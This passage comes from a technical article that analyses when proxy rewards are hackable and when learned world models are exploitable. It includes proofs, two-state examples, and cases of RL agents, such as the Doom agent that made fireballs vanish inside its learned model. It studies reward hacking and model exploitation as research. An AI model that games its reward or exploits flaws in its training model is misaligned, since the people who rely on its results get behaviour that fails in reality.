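Because the true value rises along both legs, a proxy is unhackable on the path exactly when its value does not fall on either leg. This requires a ≥ 0 and b ≥ a, the same conditions as for the three corner policies alone, so adding the infinitely many policies between the corners removes no proxies from the cone. A proxy of the form (0, 3, 2, x) is unhackable for any x from 1 to 5, and equivalent to the true reward for any x strictly between 1 and 5. The same check works for any path of straight legs on which the true value keeps rising, so the designer only needs to compare each corner with the next.

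The earlier lists of 22 and 202 policies narrowed the cone because their policies lay on two lines from π00 with overlapping true values. On the bent path, each true value occurs only once.

Adding a single policy to the path can make a safe proxy hackable. The policy π11 has a true value of 4.5 and a proxy value of 3. The policy four fifths of the way from π01 to π10 has a true value of 4.4 and a proxy value of 4.2, so the two form a hacking pair. The proxy is safe on the path and on the four deterministic policies, but not on the two sets combined. Because the true value of π11 lies strictly inside the range of the second leg, the squeezing argument applies again, and only the ray b = 4a remains.

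### Policies that depend analytically on parameters

The path's safe imperfect proxy depends on a stretch where the proxy is exactly constant while the true value changes. Many families of policies cannot have such a stretch, because their action probabilities are analytic functions of some parameters. A function is analytic if it equals its Taylor series near every point, as polynomials and exponentials do. If an analytic function on R^n is constant on some ball, however small, it is constant everywhere.

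*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows, by solving the linear equations for value, that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. The denominator is never zero because γ is less than 1, so if the action probabilities are analytic in the parameters, the value is too.

This leads to a result that is not in that preprint or in the paper by Skalse and colleagues, and it rests on the proof given here. Suppose a family has one policy for each point of R^n, its action probabilities are analytic in the parameters, and neither J1 nor J2 is constant on the family. If the two rewards are unhackable on the family, they are equivalent on it. This holds even if the family has far fewer dimensions than the space of all policies.

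To prove it, suppose that the rewards are unhackable but not equivalent. Then some pair of policies ties under one reward and not under the other. Let x and y be the parameters of such a pair, with the rewards numbered so that

J1(x) = J1(y) = c and J2(x) < J2(y).

1. By continuity, every point close enough to x is still worse than y under J2. If one of these points had a J1 value above c, it would form a hacking pair with y. So x is a local maximum of J1.
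2. In the same way, every point close enough to y is still better than x under J2, so none of them can have a J1 value below c. So y is a local minimum of J1.
3. J1 is not constant on any ball. There is therefore a point near x where J1 is below c, and a point near y where it is above c. Draw a straight line from the first to the second.
4. J1 is analytic along this line and not constant on it, so it equals c at only finitely many points of the line. At one of these, call it z, it passes from below c to above c. So z is neither a local maximum nor a local minimum of J1.
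5. Both x and z have a J1 value of c. If they differed under J2, steps 1 and 2 would make one of them a local maximum of J1 and the other a local minimum. Since z is neither, x and z tie under J2. By the same argument, y and z tie under J2.

Then x and y tie under J2, which contradicts the choice of the pair. The proof also works if the parameters range over an interval or a ball instead of all of R^n. It does not require value to be linear in visit counts, so the two values may come from different transition models.

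The proof fails at step 3 for the bent path. In this example, J1 is the proxy, and the tied policies x and y lie on the first leg, where the proxy value is always 1. The proxy value is never below 1 on the path, so no point near x has a J1 value below c.

Requiring ordinary smoothness would not rule out the safe imperfect proxy. One can parametrize the bent path so that motion along it slows down, stops for an instant at the corner and speeds up again, smoothly enough that the action probabilities have derivatives of every order. The policies are the same as before, so the same proxy is still safe and imperfect.

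### How accurate an equivalent proxy has to be

The analytic result excludes safe imperfect proxies, but equivalence can be a weak requirement on a small family. Suppose the agent takes action 1 with the same probability θ in both states. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a family of this kind, with three states, for its illustrations. In the two-state environment, the values under three rewards are:

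| Reward | Value |
|---|---|
| true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) | 1 + 6.5θ − 3θ² |
| proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) | 1 + 6θ − 4θ² |
| proxy (0, 3, 2, 3) | 1 + 7θ − 2θ² |

The true value rises from θ = 0 to θ = 1. The value under (0, 3, 2, 1) peaks at θ = 0.75 and then falls, so this proxy is hackable. The value under (0, 3, 2, 3) rises throughout, so this proxy is equivalent to the true reward on the family, even though its last entry is wrong by 1. The same proxy is hackable on the four deterministic policies, where it ranks π11 above π10. A designer with only one parameter to tune can therefore tolerate considerable errors in the proxy, provided that its value rises and falls where the true value does.

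With more parameters, this tolerance disappears. Suppose that, at some setting of the parameters, small changes can move the visit counts in k independent directions, and that some of these changes affect the true value. The changes that leave the true value the same to first order then form a (k − 1)-dimensional space. They must also leave an unhackable proxy's value the same to first order. Otherwise, combining one of them with a much smaller change that affects the true value could raise one value while lowering the other. This gives k − 1 exact linear equations for the proxy's entries.

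If k is 1, there are no equations. If k is 2 or more, a reward estimated from noisy data satisfies the equations with probability zero, provided the errors in its entries are independent and continuously distributed. On a large set, k is |S|(|A| − 1), so equivalent proxies have |S| + 1 free parameters, as found earlier. The argument uses only one setting of the family's parameters, so the family doesn't have to be analytic everywhere.

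### What this means for neural networks

A neural network computes action probabilities from a description of the state, using adjustable numbers called weights. If the description has 100 yes-or-no features, there are 2^100 states, or about 10^30. With two actions, the space of all stationary policies also has 2^100 dimensions. A network with a trillion weights can vary its policy in at most 10^12 dimensions, so its policies have no volume in that space.

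The theorem for large sets therefore does not apply directly to such a network. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* lists the set of all policies sufficiently close to a base policy as one the theorem covers, but that set includes policies that no setting of the network's weights can produce. In a very small environment, a network may have enough weights for its policies to fill a volume, and then the theorem applies.

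Whether the analytic result applies depends on the network's activation function, which each unit applies to its input. Common smooth choices, such as tanh and the logistic function, are analytic. So is softmax, the usual final step, which turns the network's outputs into positive probabilities. A network that draws its actions from these probabilities meets the condition if all its other operations are analytic too. If the true reward is non-trivial on such a network's policies, any proxy is hackable, trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

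Piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU need not meet the condition. For example, in the two-state environment, a ReLU network with a single weight θ can set the log-odds of action 1 (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of action 0) to max(θ, 0) in state 0 and min(θ, 0) in state 1. Negative values of θ change the behaviour only in state 1, and positive values change it only in state 0. The visit counts therefore trace two straight line segments that meet at θ = 0, where the agent chooses each action with probability 1/2 in both states.

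| Weight θ | True value | Value under (0, 3, 2, 1.8) |
|---|---|---|
| very negative | close to 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| very positive | close to 4.8 | close to 4.68 |

The true value rises with θ everywhere, while the proxy value is flat up to θ = 0 and rises afterwards, so the proxy is safe and imperfect for this network. Replacing ReLU with softplus, the analytic function ln(1 + e^θ), changes the log-odds to ln(1 + e^θ) in state 0 and −ln(1 + e^(−θ)) in state 1. The true and proxy values then both rise with θ everywhere, so the proxy becomes equivalent to the true reward.

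This exception is of little use for a learned reward and a realistic network. A ReLU network is smooth near almost every setting of its weights. If small changes there can move the visit counts in two or more independent directions, and some of those changes affect the true value, an unhackable proxy has to satisfy the exact equations above, which a noisy estimate will not do. The same reasoning holds in any small ball around the network's starting weights that contains such a setting, so keeping the weights close to their starting point does not make the estimate unhackable.

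Computers store each weight with a limited number of bits, so a real network can represent only finitely many policies, at most 2^(16n) for n 16-bit weights. As with rounded action probabilities, these policies can be so close together that having a finite set offers little protection. Rounding the weights can remove a hacking pair only if the reversal is small. Suppose the values of two policies differ by at least g under each reward, in opposite directions. If rounding changes each value by less than g/2, the rounded policies are still a hacking pair.

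By contrast, a network that always takes its most probable action has deterministic policies, and there are finitely many of them even if the weights are exact real numbers. Their visit counts need not be close together, so a rough proxy may be unhackable on them, as (0, 3, 2, 1) is on the four deterministic policies. This protection applies only if the system also acts deterministically during training, but most training methods sample actions at random to explore.

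## Why the proof for large sets fails for world models, and what replaces it

So far the reward could be wrong, but the transition model was exact. Many agents instead train or plan in a world model, which is a transition model learned from data. They can perform badly even when the reward is right, because the world model mispredicts the results of their actions.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this failure by analogy with hackability. Fix the reward, the starting distribution and the discount factor, and let J1 and J2 be the values under two transition models. The models are exploitable on a policy set if the set contains policies π and π′ with

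J1(π) > J1(π′) and J2(π) < J2(π′).

J1 and J2 are exploitable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ can lower J1 while raising J2. Otherwise they are unexploitable. If J1 belongs to the real environment and J2 to the world model, an agent that makes this switch does better in the world model and worse in reality. The terms "trivial" and "equivalent" apply to transition models as they do to rewards.

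The definition concerns only how a world model ranks policies. A model may greatly overestimate every policy's value and still rank the policies correctly, while a far more accurate one may misorder two policies whose values are close. Most work on world models measures how well they predict or how well the trained agent performs. To its authors' knowledge, the preprint's definition is the first notion of safety for world models based on ranking.

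### Agents trained inside a learned game

In the best-known case, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent for a scenario of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network on recordings of 10,000 games of random play to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent dies. The agent then learned entirely inside this network. Each step alive counts the same in the network as in the real game, so any difference between the two scores comes from the transition model.

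In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that, in some games, stopped the monsters from shooting at all. It could also make fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the network's "temperature", which controls how random its predictions are, and trained an agent at each setting.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
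|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scores 210 in the real game, so the agents trained at the two lowest temperatures learned nothing useful. More randomness made the tricks unreliable, and the agent trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the real game than in the learned one. Too much randomness made it hard for agents to learn from the learned game.

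The first row is the most striking, but it is not a clear case of exploitation as the preprint defines it. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does, so nearly every policy gets a nearly perfect score. Such a model is close to trivial, and training in it hardly separates good policies from bad ones. Showing a reversal would require two policies' scores in both games, but the table gives the random policy's score only in the real one. The vanishing fireballs fit the definition better, because a policy that relies on them can score higher than one that doesn't in the learned game and lower in the real one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the story, describes such an agent as optimising against "the quirks of a neural network".

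A newer case shows that the problem can be impossible to detect from inside the learned model. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy to control a team of five heroes in a battle-arena game, using only a learned model of the game. After each update, the policy played 60 real games per side. In two runs, it repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 on one side of the map, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. It never won from the other side, but neither did the opponent when playing itself. During the collapse in the slower run, reward in the learned model was only weakly correlated with real wins (r = 0.23). The policy was learning to avoid fights, and the learned model overestimated the value of doing so.

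Kieto had also changed the weights in the game's reward, so the collapse mixes errors in the reward with errors in the model. A separate experiment isolates the model's effect. Kieto trained the same starting policy with the same reward in two frozen versions of the model, an older one and one retrained on the policy's own recent games. After 40 updates, the policies from the older model won 49.0% of their real games on the winnable side, and those from the retrained model won 58.2%. On the final policy's games, the older model predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as really occurred. The evidence is thin, with two training runs per model and no named journal or conference, but it shows a loss in real performance that comes from the transition model alone.

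*Dream-MPC* (2026) compares a learned model's predicted returns with the actual returns for a trained policy that swings up a two-link pendulum, and finds only small differences over three random seeds and ten test episodes per seed. It suggests that a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step may explain why the differences are small. However, an accurate prediction for one policy doesn't show that the model ranks other policies correctly.

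The phrase "model exploitation" is recent. According to the preprint's history, researchers had been writing about "model bias" and "compounding error", terms they took from control theory, since at least the early 2010s. As early as 1995, roboticists had described controllers that worked in simulation but failed on the real machine. "Model exploitation" became common only after work by Ha and Schmidhuber and a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues on when to trust a learned model.

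### One wrong transition

In the two-state environment, action a always leads to state a. Suppose a world model gets one transition wrong. It predicts that action 1 in state 1 keeps the agent there only half the time and sends it to state 0 otherwise. The reward is (0, 3, 2, 2), as before, and it is correct. Let x be the probability that a policy takes action 1 in state 0, and y the probability that it takes action 1 in state 1. Then

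true value = (2 + 13x − 6xy) / (2 + x − y)

learned value = (2 + 13x − 3xy) / (2 + x − y/2).

The second formula is the first with y/2 in place of y. Both actions in state 1 earn a reward of 2, so action 1 matters there only because it keeps the agent in place, and the world model halves that effect.

The true values of π00, π01, π11 and π10 are 1, 2, 4.5 and 5, and their learned values are 1, 1.33, 4.8 and 5. The world model ranks these four deterministic policies correctly, but it is exploitable on the set of all stationary policies. The policy p from the third section, with x = 2/29 and y = 0, has a value of 1.4 under both models because it never takes the action that the world model gets wrong. An agent that switches from π01 to p gains 0.07 in the world model but loses 0.6 in reality.

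### The mixing proof still works

The short proof for non-stationary policies also works for transition models, with almost no change. It uses a coin toss to choose between the best and the worst policy. Under any transition model, the value of this mixture is a weighted average of the two policies' values, and the rest of the proof only compares values. So on the set of all non-stationary policies, any two non-trivial transition models are exploitable unless they are equivalent.

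The preprint's version has a small gap, because the mixture has to belong to the policy set. It does if policies may depend on the whole history, as Skalse and colleagues allow. Such a policy can reproduce the coin toss by weighting the two original policies by how probable each is given the past actions. These weights don't depend on the transition probabilities, so the same policy works under both models.

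Suppose we mix π00 and π11 equally. The preprint's policies, however, depend only on the current state and the time step. In the real two-state environment, such a policy can reproduce the mixture by choosing an action at random on the first step and then repeating whichever action matches its state. The same policy doesn't reproduce the mixture in the world model above, because an agent that always takes action 1 sometimes ends up in state 0, where this policy would switch permanently to action 0.

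The result still holds for these policies. Value is analytic along the straight line between any two of them, so the previous section's argument for analytic families applies without any mixing.

### Where the three steps fail

For stationary policies, the 2022 proof starts from two policies that tie under the first reward. It moves both close to a policy in the open part of the set, shows that the moved policies also tie under the second reward, and scales back up to show that the original pair does too. All three steps rely on the values under both rewards being linear in the same visit counts.

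With two transition models, each policy has two sets of visit counts. For π01, the counts are (1, 0, 0, 1) in the real environment and about (1.33, 0, 0, 0.67) in the world model. The learned value is linear in the world-model counts but not in the real ones.

To see what goes wrong, take π01 and a policy r with x = 2/11 and y = 0. Both have a true value of 2. Choose a base policy with x = 6/7 and y = 4/9. Let σ be the policy whose true visit counts lie one fifth of the way from the base policy's to π01's, and let σ′ be the policy whose true visit counts lie one fifth of the way from the base policy's to r's.

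| Policy | x | y | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π01 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| r | 2/11 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| base policy | 6/7 | 4/9 | 4.5 | 4.55 |
| σ (from π01) | 2/3 | 6/11 | 4 | 4 |
| σ′ (from r) | 2/3 | 16/41 | 4 | 4 |

The first step works only for the true values, which lie exactly one fifth of the way from 4.5 to 2. If the learned value were linear in the same counts, it would be 3.91 for σ and 4.04 for σ′, but it is 4 for both. Shrinking the learned visit counts instead would make the learned value linear, but it gives different policies, such as one with x ≈ 0.64 for π01.

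In the second step, the policies that tie with σ in true value form a hyperplane H1 in the space of true visit counts. The policies that tie with σ in learned value generally form a curved surface in that space. If no nearby policy forms an exploiting pair with σ, this surface must be tangent to H1 at σ, but it may curve away from H1 elsewhere, so the two contours match only to first order.

In this example, they happen to match completely. Rearranging the two formulas gives

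true value − 4 = (3x − 2)(3 − 2y) / (2 + x − y)

learned value − 4 = (3x − 2)(3 − y) / (2 + x − y/2).

Both values are above 4 when x is greater than 2/3 and below 4 when x is less than 2/3, so no stationary policy forms an exploiting pair with σ. For two rewards in one environment, this would prove that they are equivalent, because all contours of a linear function are parallel, and if the two rewards share one contour, they share them all. Here the contours through σ match, but the models are still exploitable, as p and π01 show.

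The third step then fails. σ and σ′ have equal value under both models. If we were comparing two rewards instead of two models, the difference in value between the original policies, π01 and r, would be five times the difference between σ and σ′, so it would also be zero. But the learned values of π01 and r are 1.33 and 2.

The preprint proves that the model error can be treated as a reward error for any single exploiting pair π and π′. The reward F(π′) − F(π), formed from true visit counts, gives π′ a higher value than π in the real environment, as in the world model. But this reward may order any other pair differently from the world model. No reward in the real environment can reproduce all the learned values in the example, because those values are not linear in the true visit counts.

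The reverse translation can fail even for a single pair. Suppose one reward pays 1 for every use of action 0, and another pays 1 for every use of action 1. These rewards are hackable on the set of two policies where one always takes action 0 and the other always takes action 1. But under either reward, each policy's value is the same for every transition model, so no error in the model can reverse the policies' order.

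### Comparing gradients

The preprint's replacement proof works with action probabilities, which are the same under both models. Let V(s) be the expected discounted reward from state s onwards under a given policy, r(s) the expected reward for the next action, and P(s′ | s) the probability of moving from s to s′. The Bellman equation splits V(s) into the immediate reward and everything after it:

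V(s) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) V(s′).

This gives one linear equation per state. The coefficients r(s) and P(s′ | s) are linear in the action probabilities. Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving linear equations, expresses each V(s) as one determinant divided by another, and a determinant is a polynomial in its entries. The policy's value J is the average of V(s) over the starting distribution, so it is the ratio of polynomials mentioned in the previous section. The two formulas for the example above have this form.

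A ratio of polynomials has a gradient at every policy, which is the list of rates at which the ratio changes with each free action probability. If the ratio is zero throughout an open set, it is zero everywhere, because a polynomial that is zero on an open set has only zero coefficients.

The theorem states that if two value functions J1 and J2 are non-trivial and not equivalent on a large policy set, the set contains a value inversion, which is a pair of policies that J1 and J2 rank in strictly opposite ways. This holds whatever causes J1 and J2 to differ.

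Let g1 and g2 be the gradients of J1 and J2 at some policy π in the open part of the set. If neither is a multiple of the other, there is a direction v with g1 · v = 1 and g2 · v = −1. Moving from the policy π − εv to the policy π + εv raises J1 by about 2ε and lowers J2 by about 2ε, with errors on the order of ε², so the two policies form an inversion when ε is small enough. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the same argument works with v = g1.

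In the example, one policy tosses a fair coin in both states. At that policy, a small change in x affects the true value 13 times as much as the same change in y does. For the learned value, the ratio is about 36. Raising x by 0.01 and lowering y by 0.2 therefore lowers the true value from 3.50 to 3.49 and raises the learned value from 3.44 to 3.46.

### When the gradients always agree

In the remaining case, g1 and g2 point in the same direction wherever both are non-zero in the open part. The proof then shows that J1 and J2 are equivalent, which the theorem excludes. Steps 1 to 4 concern the policies that give every action a positive probability.

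1. *Neither gradient is ever zero.* Under its own transition model, each value is linear in visit counts. The map from policies to visit counts is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so small changes in the action probabilities can move the visit counts in every direction within their flat space. If the gradient were zero at some policy, the value would not change in any of these directions, and by linearity it would be the same for every policy. But both values are non-trivial.
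2. *The gradients are parallel everywhere.* Two gradients are parallel exactly when |g1|²·|g2|² − (g1 · g2)² is zero. This expression is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities. It is zero throughout the open part, so it is zero at every policy.
3. *They point the same way everywhere.* By steps 1 and 2, g2 = λ·g1 for some number λ that varies continuously with the policy and is never zero. It is positive in the open part. The policies form a connected set, so λ cannot become negative anywhere without passing through zero.
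4. *The two values have the same ties.* Suppose π and π′ tie under J1. Draw the straight line between their visit counts under the first model. Those visit counts form a convex set, so every point on the line belongs to some policy, and by linearity J1 is constant along it. The corresponding policies form a smooth path from π to π′. Since J1 does not change along the path, the path is always at right angles to g1, and therefore also to g2. So J2 does not change either, and π and π′ tie under J2.
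5. *They have the same order.* By step 4, J2 depends on the policy only through J1, so J2 = φ(J1) for some function φ. A small step in the direction g1 raises both values, so φ is strictly increasing. Policies that never take some action are limits of policies that take every action with positive probability, so by continuity the same relation holds for them.

J1 and J2 therefore rank all stationary policies identically, which completes the proof.

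Steps 1 and 4 use linearity again, but only for one transition model at a time. Step 1 uses each model's visit counts for that model's value. Step 4 uses only the first model's visit counts, and the conclusion extends to the second model because the gradients are parallel.

The example also shows why the gradients must agree throughout an open set. The true and learned gradients point in the same direction at every policy with x = 2/3 and are not parallel at any other policy. The policies with x = 2/3 form a line in the square of all policies, so the expression in step 2 can be zero along that line without being zero everywhere.

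### What the theorem implies

On any large policy set, a world model is exploitable unless it is trivial, the true transition model is trivial, or the two are equivalent. As with rewards, excluding very random policies doesn't change this, and neither does restricting an agent to policies that score almost perfectly in its world model.

The 2022 theorem about rewards is the special case in which J1 and J2 share a transition model. The new proof allows them to have different rewards, transition models and discount factors, so it also covers systems such as Kieto's, in which both the reward and the transition model may be wrong. The previous section's result for analytic families also allows two transition models, so the same conclusion holds for neural networks, whose policy sets have no volume.

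An imperfect world model can still be equivalent to the true one if its errors do not affect value. Suppose an agent can enter a region that it can't leave and where every action earns zero reward. A world model can mispredict every movement inside that region without changing the value of any policy.

A model estimated from data is unlikely to be equivalent by chance. The expression in step 2 is also a ratio of polynomials in the world model's transition probabilities. If it is non-zero at some policy for one world model, it is non-zero at that policy for all world models except a set of probability zero. The example provides one such model for the two-state environment, so in that environment an estimate whose errors follow a continuous distribution is exploitable with probability one. This argument is not in the preprint, and it does not establish how large the reversals are.

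The preprint's example of equivalence shows that whether two models are equivalent depends on the policy set. The example uses a three-state environment with a discount factor of 0.9. The second model follows the true one with probability 0.7 and otherwise picks the next state uniformly at random. If the agent must take the first action with the same probability in every state, the policy's value rises with that probability under both models, so the models are equivalent on this family of policies, but they are exploitable on the set of all stationary policies.

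The agent's starting state is also uniformly random, so the second model is the true environment with a 30% chance of restarting at each step. A restart cuts off the consequences of earlier actions, so this model ranks policies exactly as the true one would with a discount factor of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The shorter horizon changes how much each state matters relative to the others. For the policy that chooses at random everywhere, making the first action slightly more likely in the second state raises the value 0.69 times as much as the same change in the third state under the true model, but 0.85 times as much under the second model. Raising that action's probability by 0.013 in the second state and lowering it by 0.01 in the third therefore reduces the true value but increases the value under the second model.

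The preprint, by Logan Mondal Bhamidipaty and four co-authors, doesn't mention acceptance by a journal or conference, and there seems to be no published reply to it yet. Its main proof seems correct, but the preprint should be considered unreviewed.

### Finite environments and missing states

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't cover the Doom agent, which acts on continuous codes for images and on the network's memory. The preprint leaves continuous and partially observed environments to later work.

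It also assumes that the agent can reach every state. With two transition models, this must hold under both. That is a strong assumption for a learned model, which may give a state zero probability everywhere if the state never appears in the training data. The preprint does not discuss this case.

Step 1 fails as written when a model rules out a state, because the map from policies to visit counts then has no inverse. We can easily repair the proof by leaving that state out of the model's visit counts. Steps 1 and 4 then work, because value under that model depends only on behaviour in the remaining states. The theorem therefore does not need to assume that every state is reachable.

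Missing states make exploitation easier to prove. Suppose the world model rules out a state in which the choice of action affects the true value of at least one policy. Then every open set contains a policy at which the true gradient has a non-zero entry for that state. The learned gradient has only zeros for that state but, if the world model is non-trivial, has a non-zero entry for some other state. Neither gradient is then a multiple of the other, so there is an inversion nearby.

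For example, suppose the agent in the two-state environment always starts in state 0, and the world model predicts that it never leaves. With the reward (0, 3, 2, 2), the learned value is 6x, whatever the agent does in state 1. The policy with x = 0.9 and y = 1 has a learned value of 5.4, and the policy with x = 0.85 and y = 0 has 5.1. But the second policy's true value is slightly higher, at 4.77 against 4.74, because it returns from state 1 to state 0 at once and can earn the reward for crossing again.

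## Why finite policy sets give no matching guarantee for world models

The theorem for large policy sets covers both wrong rewards and wrong transition models, but the theorem for finite sets covers only rewards. If a finite list of policies has non-collinear visit counts, every true reward has a safe imperfect proxy. The matching claim for world models would be that every such list admits a safe imperfect model, one that is non-trivial, not equivalent to the true model and unexploitable with it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* disproves this claim with a list of three policies.

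### When the transition model makes no difference

The preprint first sets aside two degenerate cases in which the transition model cannot affect any policy's value. If γ = 0, only the first reward counts, and the agent earns it before any transition. If the reward and all the policies ignore the state, each policy earns the same expected reward r at every step, so its value is r/(1 − γ). In both cases all transition models are equivalent, so no imperfect model exists.

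### Three policies that every model ranks alike

The counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent starts in each state with probability one half. It works for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, but we use γ = 0.5 here. The reward, written (1, 0, 0, 1), is 1 for action 0 in state 0 and for action 1 in state 1, and 0 otherwise. The listed policies are π00, π01 and π10.

Policy π01 earns 1 at every step, so its value is 2 under every transition model. Policy π10 earns nothing. Policy π00 earns 1 whenever it is in state 0, so its value is the expected discounted number of visits to that state. The random start contributes 0.5 to each state's count, and the two counts sum to 2, so the value of π00 is always between 0.5 and 1.5.

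| Transition model | π10 | π00 | π01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| action a leads to state a | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| every action leads to a random state | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| action a leads to the other state | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |

Every model therefore ranks the policies π10 < π00 < π01, and no two models fail to be equivalent.

The visit counts are not collinear under any model, because π00 and π01 never take action 1 in state 0, but π10 does. If three different points lie on a line and two have a zero in the same coordinate, the third must have a zero there too. The corrected theorem for rewards therefore applies to this list. For example, in the environment where action a leads to state a, lowering the last entry of the reward to 0.5 gives a safe imperfect proxy, since it ties π00 with π01 at 1.5 and leaves π10 at 0.

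So the guarantee fails for world models because every model agrees with the true one about these three policies. Exploitation cannot happen in this counterexample, and a designer could choose among the policies with any world model. The preprint's wording could lead a reader to conclude, wrongly, that exploitation is unavoidable on finite sets. The abstract states that the conditions for unhackability on finite sets "have no counterpart that precludes exploitation", and the body adds that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets".

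Exploitation can happen on other finite lists. In the preprint's three-state environment, a random search found a second model that reverses the true model's ranking of every pair of policies in a one-parameter family, so any two of those policies are an exploiting pair for the two models.

The counterexample works because the rewards alone settle the ranking. A simple bound, which is not in the preprint, extends this to other lists. Let r₀ be a policy's expected reward on the first step, and let m and M be its lowest and highest expected reward in any state. The later steps have a total weight of γ/(1 − γ), so under every transition model the policy's value lies between

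r₀ + m·γ/(1 − γ) and r₀ + M·γ/(1 − γ).

If these ranges do not overlap for two policies, no error in the transition model can reverse their order. With the reward (0, 3, 2, 2) and γ = 0.5, the range is 1 to 3 for π00 and π01, and 4.5 to 5.5 for π10 and π11. A designer who picks the best of the four policies in any world model will therefore pick π10 or π11. Their true values in the two-state environment are 5 and 4.5, so the chosen policy's true value is at most 0.5 below the best.

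Requiring models to rank policies alike is weaker than requiring value equivalence, an older condition for learned models. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that we should distinguish models only by their results on the policies and functions we will use them with. A policy's Bellman operator takes a function that assigns a number to each state and returns the immediate reward plus the discounted expected number at the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if these operators give the same results under both models. If the functions include the policies' own state values, each policy has the same value under both models. The three models in the table rank the policies alike but give π00 three different values, so they are not value equivalent for such a set of functions.

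### Where the path argument breaks

The proof for rewards follows a path from the true reward R to −R and stops at the first tie. A tie must occur because −R reverses every strict preference. A transition model cannot be negated in this way, because its probabilities must be nonnegative and sum to 1.

A path can join any two transition models, because a weighted average of two transition models is also a transition model. But there may be no model that reverses any preference. The counterexample has no such model, so every strict preference holds along every path.

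Swapping the effects of the two actions sometimes works in place of the negative. One example uses the four deterministic policies, the reward (0, 3, 2, 2), and a world model in which each action has the other action's effect with probability t.

| t | π00 | π01 | π11 | π10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 4.75 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5.5 | 5 |

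At t = 0.5, every action leads to a random state. This model ties two pairs of policies and reverses none, so it is a safe imperfect model. For larger t, both pairs are reversed, so the model is exploitable.

In the real environment, no reward can produce the ranking at t = 0.5. The formulas in terms of a and b show that any reward that ties π00 with π01 and also π11 with π10 must tie all four policies. A wrong model can therefore misrank policies in ways that a wrong reward cannot.

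For this list and reward, whether a model is safe depends only on how q₀ and q₁ compare, where q₀ and q₁ are the probabilities that action 0 and action 1 keep the agent in state 1. Both actions earn 2 in state 1, so the choice between them affects the return only through the next state. Staying in state 1 helps a policy that earns nothing in state 0 and hurts one that earns 3 there. The model therefore has the true ranking if q₁ > q₀, ties both pairs if q₁ = q₀, and reverses both if q₁ < q₀.

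A world model can thus mispredict every transition out of state 0 and still be equivalent to the true one, as long as it correctly identifies which action is more likely to keep the agent in state 1. But a safe imperfect model needs q₁ and q₀ to be exactly equal, and they almost never will be when estimated from noisy data. In practice the estimated model will be either equivalent or exploitable, just as an estimated reward is either equivalent or hackable on a list without ties.

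### What survives of the argument

The continuity part of the proof still works if a suitable end point exists. The two results below are not in the preprint and rest on the proofs given here.

Suppose the true model is non-trivial on a finite list of policies, and a continuous path of non-trivial models connects the true model to a non-equivalent one. Then the path contains a safe imperfect model.

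The proof follows the path to the point where models stop having the true ranking. Every earlier model has that ranking, so by continuity the model at that point keeps all the true ties and reverses no strict preference. If it is not equivalent to the true model, it has turned a strict preference into a tie, so it is safe and imperfect. If it is equivalent, there are models arbitrarily soon after it that are not. The list has finitely many strict preferences, so they all remain strict soon enough after that point. A non-equivalent model there can only have broken some of the true model's ties, so it is also safe and imperfect.

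The path must avoid trivial models because otherwise all the preferences might become ties at once. Suppose three policies always take action 0 in state 0, and take action 1 in state 1 with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. With the reward (0, 3, 2, 2), their true values are 1, 1.33 and 2. If the two actions swap effects, the values are 3, 2.4 and 2.

Under any model, that probability affects the value of these policies only through the chance of staying in state 1, and a higher chance always raises the value. Every model therefore ranks the three policies in the true order, ties them all or reverses the order. Every path from the true model to the swapped one passes through a trivial model. On this list, every non-trivial model is either equivalent to the true one or exploitable.

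The visit counts of those three policies are collinear, but collinearity in the real environment does not rule out a safe imperfect model. One example is the list of π00, π11 and the policy that stays in its current state with probability 3/4. The third policy's visit counts are halfway between those of the other two, so this list has no safe imperfect proxy for the reward (0, 3, 2, 2). But it has a safe imperfect model, in which each action has the other's effect with probability 7/8.

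| Policy | True value | Value in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| π00 | 1 | 2.75 |
| stays with probability 3/4 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| π11 | 4.5 | 5.375 |

The world model ranks the two worst policies equally and π11 above them. We cannot predict this from visit counts under the true model, because the three policies' counts are collinear there but not under the world model. So a finite policy set can allow safe imperfect proxies but no safe imperfect world models, or the reverse.

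### The open question

The preprint's question is which conditions on a finite list of policies and a task (everything in the decision process except the transition model) are necessary and sufficient for some pair of models to be non-trivial, non-equivalent and unexploitable. The existence of such a pair is a weaker property than the one the theorem for rewards guarantees, because neither model has to be the true one.

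Such a pair exists if and only if some non-trivial model ties two policies that another model ranks strictly.

One direction is immediate, because if two models rank policies differently without reversing any pair, one of them must tie two policies that the other separates.

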